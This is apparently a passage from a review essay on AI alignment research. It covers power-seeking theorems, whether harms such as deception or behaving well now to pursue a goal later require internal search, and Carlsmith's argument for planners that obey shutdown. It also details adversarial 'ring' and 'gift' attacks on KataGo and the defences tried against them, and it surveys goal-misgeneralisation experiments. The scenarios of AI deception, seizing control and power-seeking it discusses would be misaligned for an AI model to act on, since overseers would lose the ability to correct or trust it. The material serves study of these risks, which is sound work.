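Each setting that favours A then has n partners that favour B, and no two of these settings have a partner in common. So among all the rearrangements of any one setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In *Pac-Man*, n is 2, which gives the ratio of four to two.

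A very simple procedure can satisfy the theorem. One of the paper's examples reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death does not, because no setting changes its choice. Agents can usually reach many more outcomes if they stay alive and keep their options open, so under most settings a retargetable procedure will favour the outcomes that require this. Turner and Tadepalli describe this as a tendency to seek power.

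"Most" refers to a count of rearranged settings. Developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them at random, so the theorem does not give the probability that a real system will seek power. It also matters whether the settings retarget single actions or final outcomes. If the player at the start of *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions and dies unless it climbs down the ladder, a procedure that chooses by the value of single actions will pick one of the four fatal ones under most settings. Only a procedure that responds to the value of final outcomes will usually survive.

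Reaching chosen outcomes takes skill. The learning algorithm DQN was too weak to leave the game's first room, so no choice of reward could have sent it to another room. Even the paper's "random" procedure needs this skill, because it picks a final scene at random and then reaches it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. They expect better training methods to be more retargetable.

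They apply the theorem to advanced agents by speculating that such an agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different rewards would give it different goals. This application partly depends on learned search, although the proof does not. A network of habits might also be skilled enough to reach distant outcomes, and the theorem could then apply to it, but someone would have to show that it had that skill.

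### Why a failed argument for danger does not prove safety

A sceptic could reject all of these arguments and still have no evidence that systems without search are safe. Demski makes a similar point in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He describes someone who, by analogy with evolution, expected learned optimisers to arise in networks trained to pursue reward but not in networks trained only to predict text. Demski replies that the analogy only illustrated one way the problem might arise, and that the problem could arise in some other way in a system the analogy does not fit. Calling such a system safe requires a positive argument that it will not become harmful.

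He argues that this is difficult because some of the networks that training could produce are harmful. Training keeps only the few networks that score best, and some of the harmful ones score very well, so there is some chance of ending up with one of them. The argument is a good reason to look for guarantees, but it is a poor basis for predicting disaster because it does not establish how large that chance is.

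Demski also finds "internal search" too vague for a mathematical proof and lists properties that researchers could try to rule out instead. The broadest is ordinary error in new situations. A strong enough guarantee against error would cover every harmful system, whether it searched or not. But the guarantee would have to weight errors by how much they matter, because a system that makes very few mistakes might make one when it would do the most harm. Demski doubts that another proposal, penalising long computations, would work, since a system could spread a dangerous calculation over the whole time it was in use.

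### Which harms need search

According to the reassuring argument, a system that only follows rules of thumb has no wrong goal, breaks down in new situations and cannot plan to deceive anyone. The objections do most damage to the first two of these premises. What remains depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Does it need search? |
|---|---|
| A skilled habit continues where it does damage | No |
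| A system misleads people in a way that training rewarded by mistake | No |
| A system keeps pushing towards a bad outcome despite disturbances | No, if it can sense and correct them |
| A system finds a way round an obstacle unlike any in training | Usually, unless one of its rules happens to work |
| A system behaves well for now so that it can pursue another goal later | Yes, although a rule could copy the pattern if training had rewarded it |

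Harms that need no search can still be serious. If a company runs thousands of copies of a model, they share the same habits and may all go wrong in the same new situation. But a system that cannot plan will not conceal a habit to protect it, so testers who happen to create the right situation should see the failure, and developers can then train against it. This gives some reassurance, provided that nothing else in the system searches, including any reasoning the model writes down and any programs it runs.

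### Planners whose motives concern actions

Safety might come from an agent's motives as well as from the absence of search. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith considers agents that can plan but whose most important motives are about actions rather than outcomes. An agent that wanted to minimise lying in the world might tell one lie to prevent five. An agent that simply refuses to lie would not, even if it could foresee that refusing now would lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks an AI should follow instructions in this second way, so that it would obey an order to shut down even though it could then follow no further instructions.

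Replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, he accepts that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong long-term goal would produce a future of almost no value to people. But he argues that developers do not need to build an agent with such a goal. An agent that refuses certain actions only has to refuse the dangerous ones it actually gets a chance to take. Its reasons for refusing could be strange, much as image classifiers are often reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would. Even so, he thinks relying on such refusals would be extremely dangerous in systems more intelligent than people.

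But people will also want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as profits, when instructed to. A planner that refuses to lie may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. Suppose there are 20 ways to seize control of a company, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of involving something the agent refuses to do. The chance that its refusals rule out all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In the other 64 per cent of cases, at least one way remains open. A capable planner could find it, whereas a system that only followed habits would take it only if a habit happened to lead there. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict the agent's options as well. If there were only two ways to seize control, the same refusals would rule out both about 90 per cent of the time.

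## Does intense training in one domain produce robust skill?

All four views depend on how well an agent's skills hold up when conditions change. The board game Go is a good test case because its best programs have played many millions of training games and are far stronger than any human. The reward is also exact. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so neither human raters nor a badly chosen score can explain a failure.

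### How a Go program learns

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

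KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest Go program with public code. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a board position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search then explores sequences of moves, concentrating on those the network rates highly. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

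The program trains by self-play, playing both sides of each game. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search preferred and its win estimates match the results. The improved network then guides a better search, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

KataGo's strongest network in 2022 had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one graphics processor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that it plays like one of Europe's top 100 players without search, and better than any human with about 128 or more search visits per move.

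### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that plays itself practises mainly on positions that its own style of play produces. If neither side ever builds a certain shape, the network gets almost no feedback about it, and inductive bias largely determines how it plays when that shape appears. Its opponent is a copy with the same blind spots, so if the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the opponent will probably not attack it.

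Training also selects for a high average win rate. Suppose a trap comes up in one of every 10,000 self-play games, and the program always loses those games. Winning them would raise its average win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so training only weakly rewards fixing the problem. But an opponent who can set the trap at will can win nearly every game.

The standard measure of worst-case skill is exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a policy than it would against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. This player would draw every game in self-play, so those results would not reveal its weakness.

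Certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go is a policy that no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute a program's exploitability exactly, but any opponent's win rate against the program gives a lower bound. Before 2022 there was some reason to expect strong programs to have low exploitability, because researchers had argued that in games like Go, rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as players improve.

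### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but while searching it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It started with random parameters and played against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally later ones with more search. The team trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

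The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules a few stray enemy stones were enough to stop most of KataGo's territory from counting. After the team added a rule that let KataGo pass only when this could not change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

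They repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary, which used just under 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It works on the unpatched program too:

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

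The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses one move before KataGo loses the ring.

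People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked program on a public Go server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting its opponents' moves as though it were playing KataGo. A player this weak should never beat a superhuman program, so even a few wins suggest a shared flaw. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand, and Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged rings of stones in test positions. The low win rates show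 that this adversary transfers badly, but they are weaker evidence of how safe the other programs would be from an adversary trained against them.

### Why rings of stones cause trouble

*Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about the attack, reports Wu's theory that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when it closes into a loop. In the discussion, Wu points out that KataGo solves similar problems without a large loop but consistently fails when there is one.

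A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* recommends studying eyes instead of liberties. Suppose the network adds up a group's eyes by passing partial counts from each stone to its neighbours. This gives the right total for a branching group, but on a ring the count can travel around and add the same eye again, so a group with one eye looks like a group with two. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training games, so this miscount would explain why KataGo is so confident just before it loses.

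If this is right, the flaw is a case of underspecification. A correct counting method and one that works only on trees give the same answer in nearly all self-play positions, and training happened to produce the second.

### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and two defences of their own. They had expected Go to be an easy case for robustness because the programs are far better than people on average, an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and a human novice can quickly learn to avoid the trap.

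Wu's networks learned to beat the original adversary, but the team trained an adversary further until it could beat them with a ring of a slightly different shape. It won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. After Wu added examples of this attack to the training data, the team found another attack that worked on the May 2024 network.

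They also found a new weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. The network makes this mistake even though one of its inputs marks the forbidden moves. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but was less effective with more search.

The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time, but lost many games to the last one, which was trained with only 26 per cent as much computing power. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only about 4 per cent at 4,096. The arms race made it much harder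 for an adversary trained with little computing power to beat a program that searches deeply, without ruling out a successful attack that uses more.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, trained entirely on its own games. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches, and many people suspected that this was why KataGo could not recognise a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new network reached the level of top humans with enough search, but it had the same weakness. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, who had earlier blamed convolutions, conceded that this explanation looked wrong.

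| Defence | Original adversary | Strongest newly trained adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (May 2024 network) | Beaten reliably | Wins 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Beaten reliably | Wins 42% |
| Vision transformer | Wins 2.5% (at 512 visits) | Wins 78% |

*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes both designs. The original adversary's average success rate was 70.44 per cent against the older design and is much lower against the mixed network. However, every defence in the table also did well against the original adversary. An adversary trained against the mixed network would be a harder test.

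Part of the difficulty is the number of possible rings. Wu notes that the ring may have a large eye, a small one or none; its stones may be solidly or loosely connected; the group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled; and the ring may be racing to capture its neighbours, trying to make eyes, or both. Those four features give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, and rings also vary in size and location. A person who understands the trap can handle them all, but the networks seem to learn them piecemeal.

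Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because their transformer, like KataGo, learned through self-play. They cannot rule out a problem with deep learning in general. A robust Go program may still be possible. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so a way to generate varied attacks with less computing power would help. Another option is to train against a population of different opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a related method, MAESTRO, which selects opponents and environments together so that the agent meets difficult combinations.

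### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have since adopted transformers, and their May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. Greater average strength is not evidence that the ring problem has gone, especially since Tseng's transformer had it too. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

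KataGo also lost a match in July 2026 to a human who used ordinary play. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game and won the next two. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin started with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he used a long opening sequence to settle much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and won by four and a half points. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play, while Pelrine could give a strong program nine stones and win with the ring.

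### What a robust agent must have learned

Two theorems describe what an agent must know if its skill survives a wide range of changes. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the first in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). Their agent makes a decision whose result depends on several variables in its environment. Someone intervenes on those variables, for instance by fixing one at a certain value, and the agent may choose a different policy for each intervention. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best achievable one.

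If the regret stays small under all such interventions and mixtures of them, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, which specifies what affects what and how strongly. If the regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact. Suppose an agent checks a barometer to decide whether to bring an umbrella. If it still chooses well after somebody pushes the needle down by hand, and after the climate changes, its choices show that the needle does not cause the rain.

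The theorem has two main conditions. The decision must not affect the variables that determine its result, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. There must also be no single policy that is best under all the interventions. Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, which excludes special cases where probabilities cancel exactly.

The second theorem, which Richens and colleagues proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), uses a range of goals instead of a range of interventions. Here the agent's actions may change the environment. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also be competent at every goal built from up to n steps, meaning that its chance of success is at least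 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

One can then recover p, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by giving the agent a choice of goals. In a simplified version, the agent will try an action ten times, and must first bet that it will work "at most r times" or "more than r times". If the action has a 0.3 probability of working, a perfect agent bets on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most r" from 3 upwards. We can infer from the switch at 3 out of 10 that the probability is about 0.3. Longer goals give better estimates. For a perfect agent and the same probability, the maximum error falls from about 0.22 with 10 attempts to about 0.02 with 1,000. The guarantee doesn't cover goals that take only one step, so an agent that looks only one step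 ahead need not have learned a model.

Excellence at Go does not meet the conditions of either theorem. A Go player's moves change the board on which the result depends, which the 2024 theorem excludes. More importantly, a high win rate in self-play means low regret on average over a narrow range of positions, whereas the theorem requires low regret under every intervention in a wide set. The 2025 theorem requires competence at many different goals, but KataGo trained to win and has never had to pursue goals such as losing by exactly three points or building a certain shape. That theorem also requires an environment that can return to earlier states, and a finished game cannot.

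The theorems show that robust agents must have learned a model, not that an agent with a model will be robust when computing power is limited. KataGo's search has a perfect model of how each move changes the board, because Wu programmed in the rules. But the search cannot play out every possible game, so it relies on the network's estimate of who is winning, and this estimate is what fails. The theorems also do not establish that an agent searches through its model, or which goal it uses the model for.

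### A broken skill in a system that searches

KataGo's losses to the ring attack are capability misgeneralisation. The training reward was correct and gave nothing for a loss. No proxy goal explains the moves either, since KataGo gains nothing else by letting the ring die, and it rated the moves it chose as winning.

The passing trick is less clear-cut. Human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones before they count, and by that convention KataGo would often have been right to pass. An observer could therefore describe it as playing competently for the wrong scoring rule. But the trick works only when KataGo searches little or not at all, which suggests a mistake that more search corrects rather than a lasting goal.

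KataGo is an optimiser in the strict sense, although its programmers wrote the search, whereas studies of chess and Sokoban programs suggest that networks can learn to search by themselves. Its failure complicates the argument that agents that follow rules break down in new situations while agents that search find a solution. KataGo's search judges the positions it reaches with a learned network, so if the network is wrong about all of them, KataGo plays into the trap with high confidence. More search helps because it is more likely to reach the capture itself. Wang and colleagues therefore regard search as useful for robustness but insufficient by itself.

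The losses are also consistent. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games in one test, so almost none of its error varied between attempts. Under the hot mess theory, one would expect a very capable system's errors to vary much more. KataGo lost this consistently without having an unintended goal.

The Go experiments are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's view than they may appear. They show that superhuman skill need not carry over reliably to new situations, even within one game. But they did not separate winning from a proxy for winning, so they could not show whether the agent's goal would have failed before its skill did. KataGo was also frozen while the adversary trained. An agent that kept learning from its losses might have corrected the mistake, as Soares expects of errors that have visible consequences.

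### Doubts about the importance for safety

When the team presented the attack on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, some readers were not surprised, because neural networks that classify images have similar blind spots. One of the researchers replied that before the project, about half the people they spoke to had thought such a weakness very unlikely and the rest had thought it obvious. Another reader called the attack a curiosity at best and expected further training to remove the weakness. Training had not done so by May 2024, about a year and a half after Wu began adding ring positions.

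Ordinary changes in conditions may seldom expose such weaknesses if nobody is looking for them. Many professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the ring before they did. They also acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Similar weaknesses in a dangerous AI might not help people stop it. A commenter in a related discussion argued that an attacker needs a copy that stays unchanged long enough to be studied, and that an AI that kept retraining improved versions of itself would not provide one.

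The researchers' main concern about alignment is the use of one AI system to judge another. If the judge has blind spots, the system being trained will earn high scores by exploiting them. A critic on the forum replied that people can correct the judge whenever this happens, so the real drawback is that training needs more human feedback. One of the researchers largely accepted this for ordinary training from human feedback, but not for work too complex for people to assess, because no one could correct the judge. The judge's lack of skill would then cause reward misspecification for the system it trains.

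## Experiments in which agents keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

KataGo lost to the ring attack because its skill broke down. Two papers from 2022 report the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the first explicit demonstrations in trained networks, using small video games. Shah and colleagues, who proposed the name "goal misgeneralisation", added cases from other kinds of training, including one in a language model. Much later work repeats, tests or reinterprets these founding results.

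Both teams first had to say when an observer is justified in describing behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their definition from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. One can treat the system as a device, meaning a fixed mapping from what it senses to what it does, or as an agent that acts to achieve some goal. The better description predicts the behaviour well without being too complicated.

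Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case between a device and an agent, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much simpler to describe as an agent, even when it plays without any search. Described as a device, it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

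The mathematical version compares two probabilities. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. An observer lists the possible reward functions R and the possible devices d, and gives each a prior weight η for how plausible it seems beforehand. Averaging over each list gives two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

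p_agt is the probability that an agent with some reward from a given list would produce the observed trajectory, and p_dev is the probability that some device would produce it. According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average there. The observer can then estimate the behavioural objective by finding the rewards that make the trajectory most probable.

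### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on four kinds of behaviour in a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted the trajectories instead of training networks to produce them, so the experiment tests the definition but provides no further evidence that networks misgeneralise.

Each possible goal was to reach one particular square, and every goal had the same prior weight. The devices could sense only their last move and what lay directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. Both agents and devices could slip and make a different move from time to time. The results appear as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation:

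| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the last column follows from the other two:

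P(agent | τ) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

where A is the agent figure and D the device figure. For the misgeneralising policy, A − D is −15.9. The trajectory is therefore about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture, and the policy is almost certainly an agent. Since it also misses the intended goal, it meets the definition. The policy in the last row is just as clearly an agent, but it earns the reward, so nothing has gone wrong.

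For the broken policy, the rounded figures differ by 3, which gives a probability of about 0.05. The printed value of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is within rounding error. The policy is more likely to be a device, but only because neither description fits it. It makes up to 50 random moves, and 50 random choices among four directions have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The device mixture therefore does no better than chance, and the agent mixture does slightly worse.

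The verdict also depends on which goals and devices the observer lists. For example, the corner-seeker on the five-by-five grid moves right four times and then up four times. To explain this by a goal, an observer has to pick the corner out of 25 squares. An agent heading for the corner could just as well go up as right along the bottom edge, so each of the first four moves has a probability of one half. The goal and the moves together therefore have a probability of 1/25 × 1/16 = 1/400.

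A device needs a table with four entries: start by moving right, keep going right while the way is clear, turn up at the wall, and keep going up. With four possible moves for each entry, the correct table has a prior weight of 1/4⁴ = 1/256. If we consider only the device and agent explanations, the probability that the corner-seeker is an agent is about 0.39. It would not count as goal misgeneralisation, even though "reach the corner" always predicts where it ends up. In a maze that forced detours, this table would soon fail, and a policy that still reached the corner would look much more like an agent.

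### Whether the agent could have done the right thing

The definition in Shah and colleagues uses no probabilities and applies to any learning system. It has two parts. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. The tuning might consist of a better prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it already does well at that goal. Goal misgeneralisation then means that, in the new setting,

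- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The two definitions differ mainly in the capability they require. Suppose someone moves the coin to a ledge higher than the agent has learned to jump. If the agent runs skilfully to the end of the level, it meets the definition of Langosco and colleagues. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, because the agent could not have fetched the coin. They describe their account of capability as provisional, and it does not define "quickly" exactly.

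The example of a flight-booking assistant makes the definition concrete, because the assistant's goal consists of three numbers. The assistant watches Alice choose flights and looks for weights on cost, stops and night travel that fit her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops the most. In both training examples, she picks the only non-stop flight. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices equally well, and the assistant happens to learn them instead.

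The assistant then chooses between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 4 and a night one that costs 8. They score −4 and −11 by Alice's weights but 4 and 10 by the assistant's, so it books the more expensive night flight. Changing two numbers would make it choose correctly, so this is a goal failure rather than a lack of skill.

Later definitions keep the same core idea. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) require that there be a second reward, and that the agent act as if it is maximising both rewards in training but only the second in new environments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires the agent to be robustly capable at pursuing another goal while doing very badly at the intended one. It applies this to honesty, noting that a system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest,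 even if every evaluation in training was correct.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

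Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The huge variety of training levels had made their skills robust, but the coin was at the end of every level, so training never distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end.

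Two replications support this reading. Shah and colleagues trained agents of a different design. These agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they had been collecting coins by running into them. Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude program that only moves or jumps to the right managed 55.50 per cent. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the agent had passed the coin, which was still in plain view, and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

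In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues ran something close to the tuning test in Shah and colleagues' definition. They used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate rewards, roughly "get the coin" and "go right", and let a person choose between them. They then trained an agent for 100,000 more steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward, and it collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of the levels. The extra training was only a two-thousandth of the 200 million steps that the standard agent had needed, so the agent apparently already had much of the skill for fetching the coin.

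Langosco and colleagues ran two maze experiments in which the agent is a mouse. In the first, a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. In the second, the training target was a yellow line in a random place, so position could not serve as a proxy. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

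In the fourth game, which Matthew Barnett had proposed, the agent needs a key to open a chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward.

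Collecting keys, the proxy goal, was a step towards the intended goal. Keys were also easier to learn from, because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward. But the agent did not keep all of its skill. The game shows pictures of the agent's keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect them. This would gain nothing even for an agent whose goal was to collect keys, so part of the lost reward came from misreading the screen.

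### An actor and a critic that disagree

In all these games, the agent had two parts, an actor and a critic, that shared most of one network. The actor chose the moves. The critic estimated how much reward would follow from the current situation, and training used those estimates to calculate whether a move had turned out better than expected. If an agent has one goal, both parts should reflect it.

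Langosco and colleagues showed a CoinRun agent's critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to assign high value to the wall that the coin had always been next to in training.

They then made that wall permeable. The actor walked straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor with the same proxy as the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor's proxy was "move right" and the critic's was "be at the wall", while the intended goal was to get the coin.

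Anyone who examined only the critic would therefore have misidentified the agent's goal. The experiment also raises the possibility that an actor could pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one, though in this case both were wrong.

### Monsters, trees and a misleading guide

Most of the examples so far depend on moving or replacing an object. Shah and colleagues wanted to show that a shift can arise in other ways, including from the agent's own behaviour.

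In the first game, the agent lives on a 14 by 14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It earns one point for each apple and loses one point each time it collides with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them in episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, when they could have collected more apples. The game itself was unchanged, but the agents had brought about a situation that their training had hardly covered. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step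 episodes, but they still collected some apples. Their goal lay somewhere between "shields when there are monsters" and "always shields".

In the second game, an agent learns continuously, with no separate test, on a 10 by 10 grid and earns a point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear more slowly as fewer remain. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree in one step is about 22 per cent when five trees are left, 9 per cent when one is left, and one in a million when none are. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

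Shah and colleagues interpret this as a skilled agent that aims to chop as fast as possible. One could also describe it as an agent that had not yet learned how trees grow back. The agent took a long time to find the sustainable policy, so it is doubtful that it could have been "quickly tuned" to follow that policy, as the definition requires.

The next case is stronger, partly because the researchers did not design it to fail. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order that changed each episode. A partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits, and the agent could observe the rewards it received.

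Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it round the obstacles and accumulated penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The same trained agent thus showed both goal misgeneralisation and a failure of capability. The comparison also supports the claim that goal misgeneralisation can do more harm, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores about 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the anti-expert scored well below zero.

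### A language model that asks for the value of 6

Another case in the paper involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of simple sums such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. They also wrote in the prompt that the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values.

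Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user had told it the value. The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. The examples in the prompt fitted this goal as well as the intended one, because every example had at least one unknown.

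This is a clear case of ambiguous examples, but calling the learned behaviour a "goal" overstates it. "Ask first, then answer" is a fixed pattern that a device could follow, and the model faced no obstacle in following it. Gopher's arithmetic was also unreliable, even on such small sums. The paper presents the last case, InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store, only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation.

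### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

An experiment can show that an agent missed the intended goal, but identifying the goal it pursued instead is harder. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their results. For example, before they made the wall permeable, "go to the wall" explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour as well as "move right" did.

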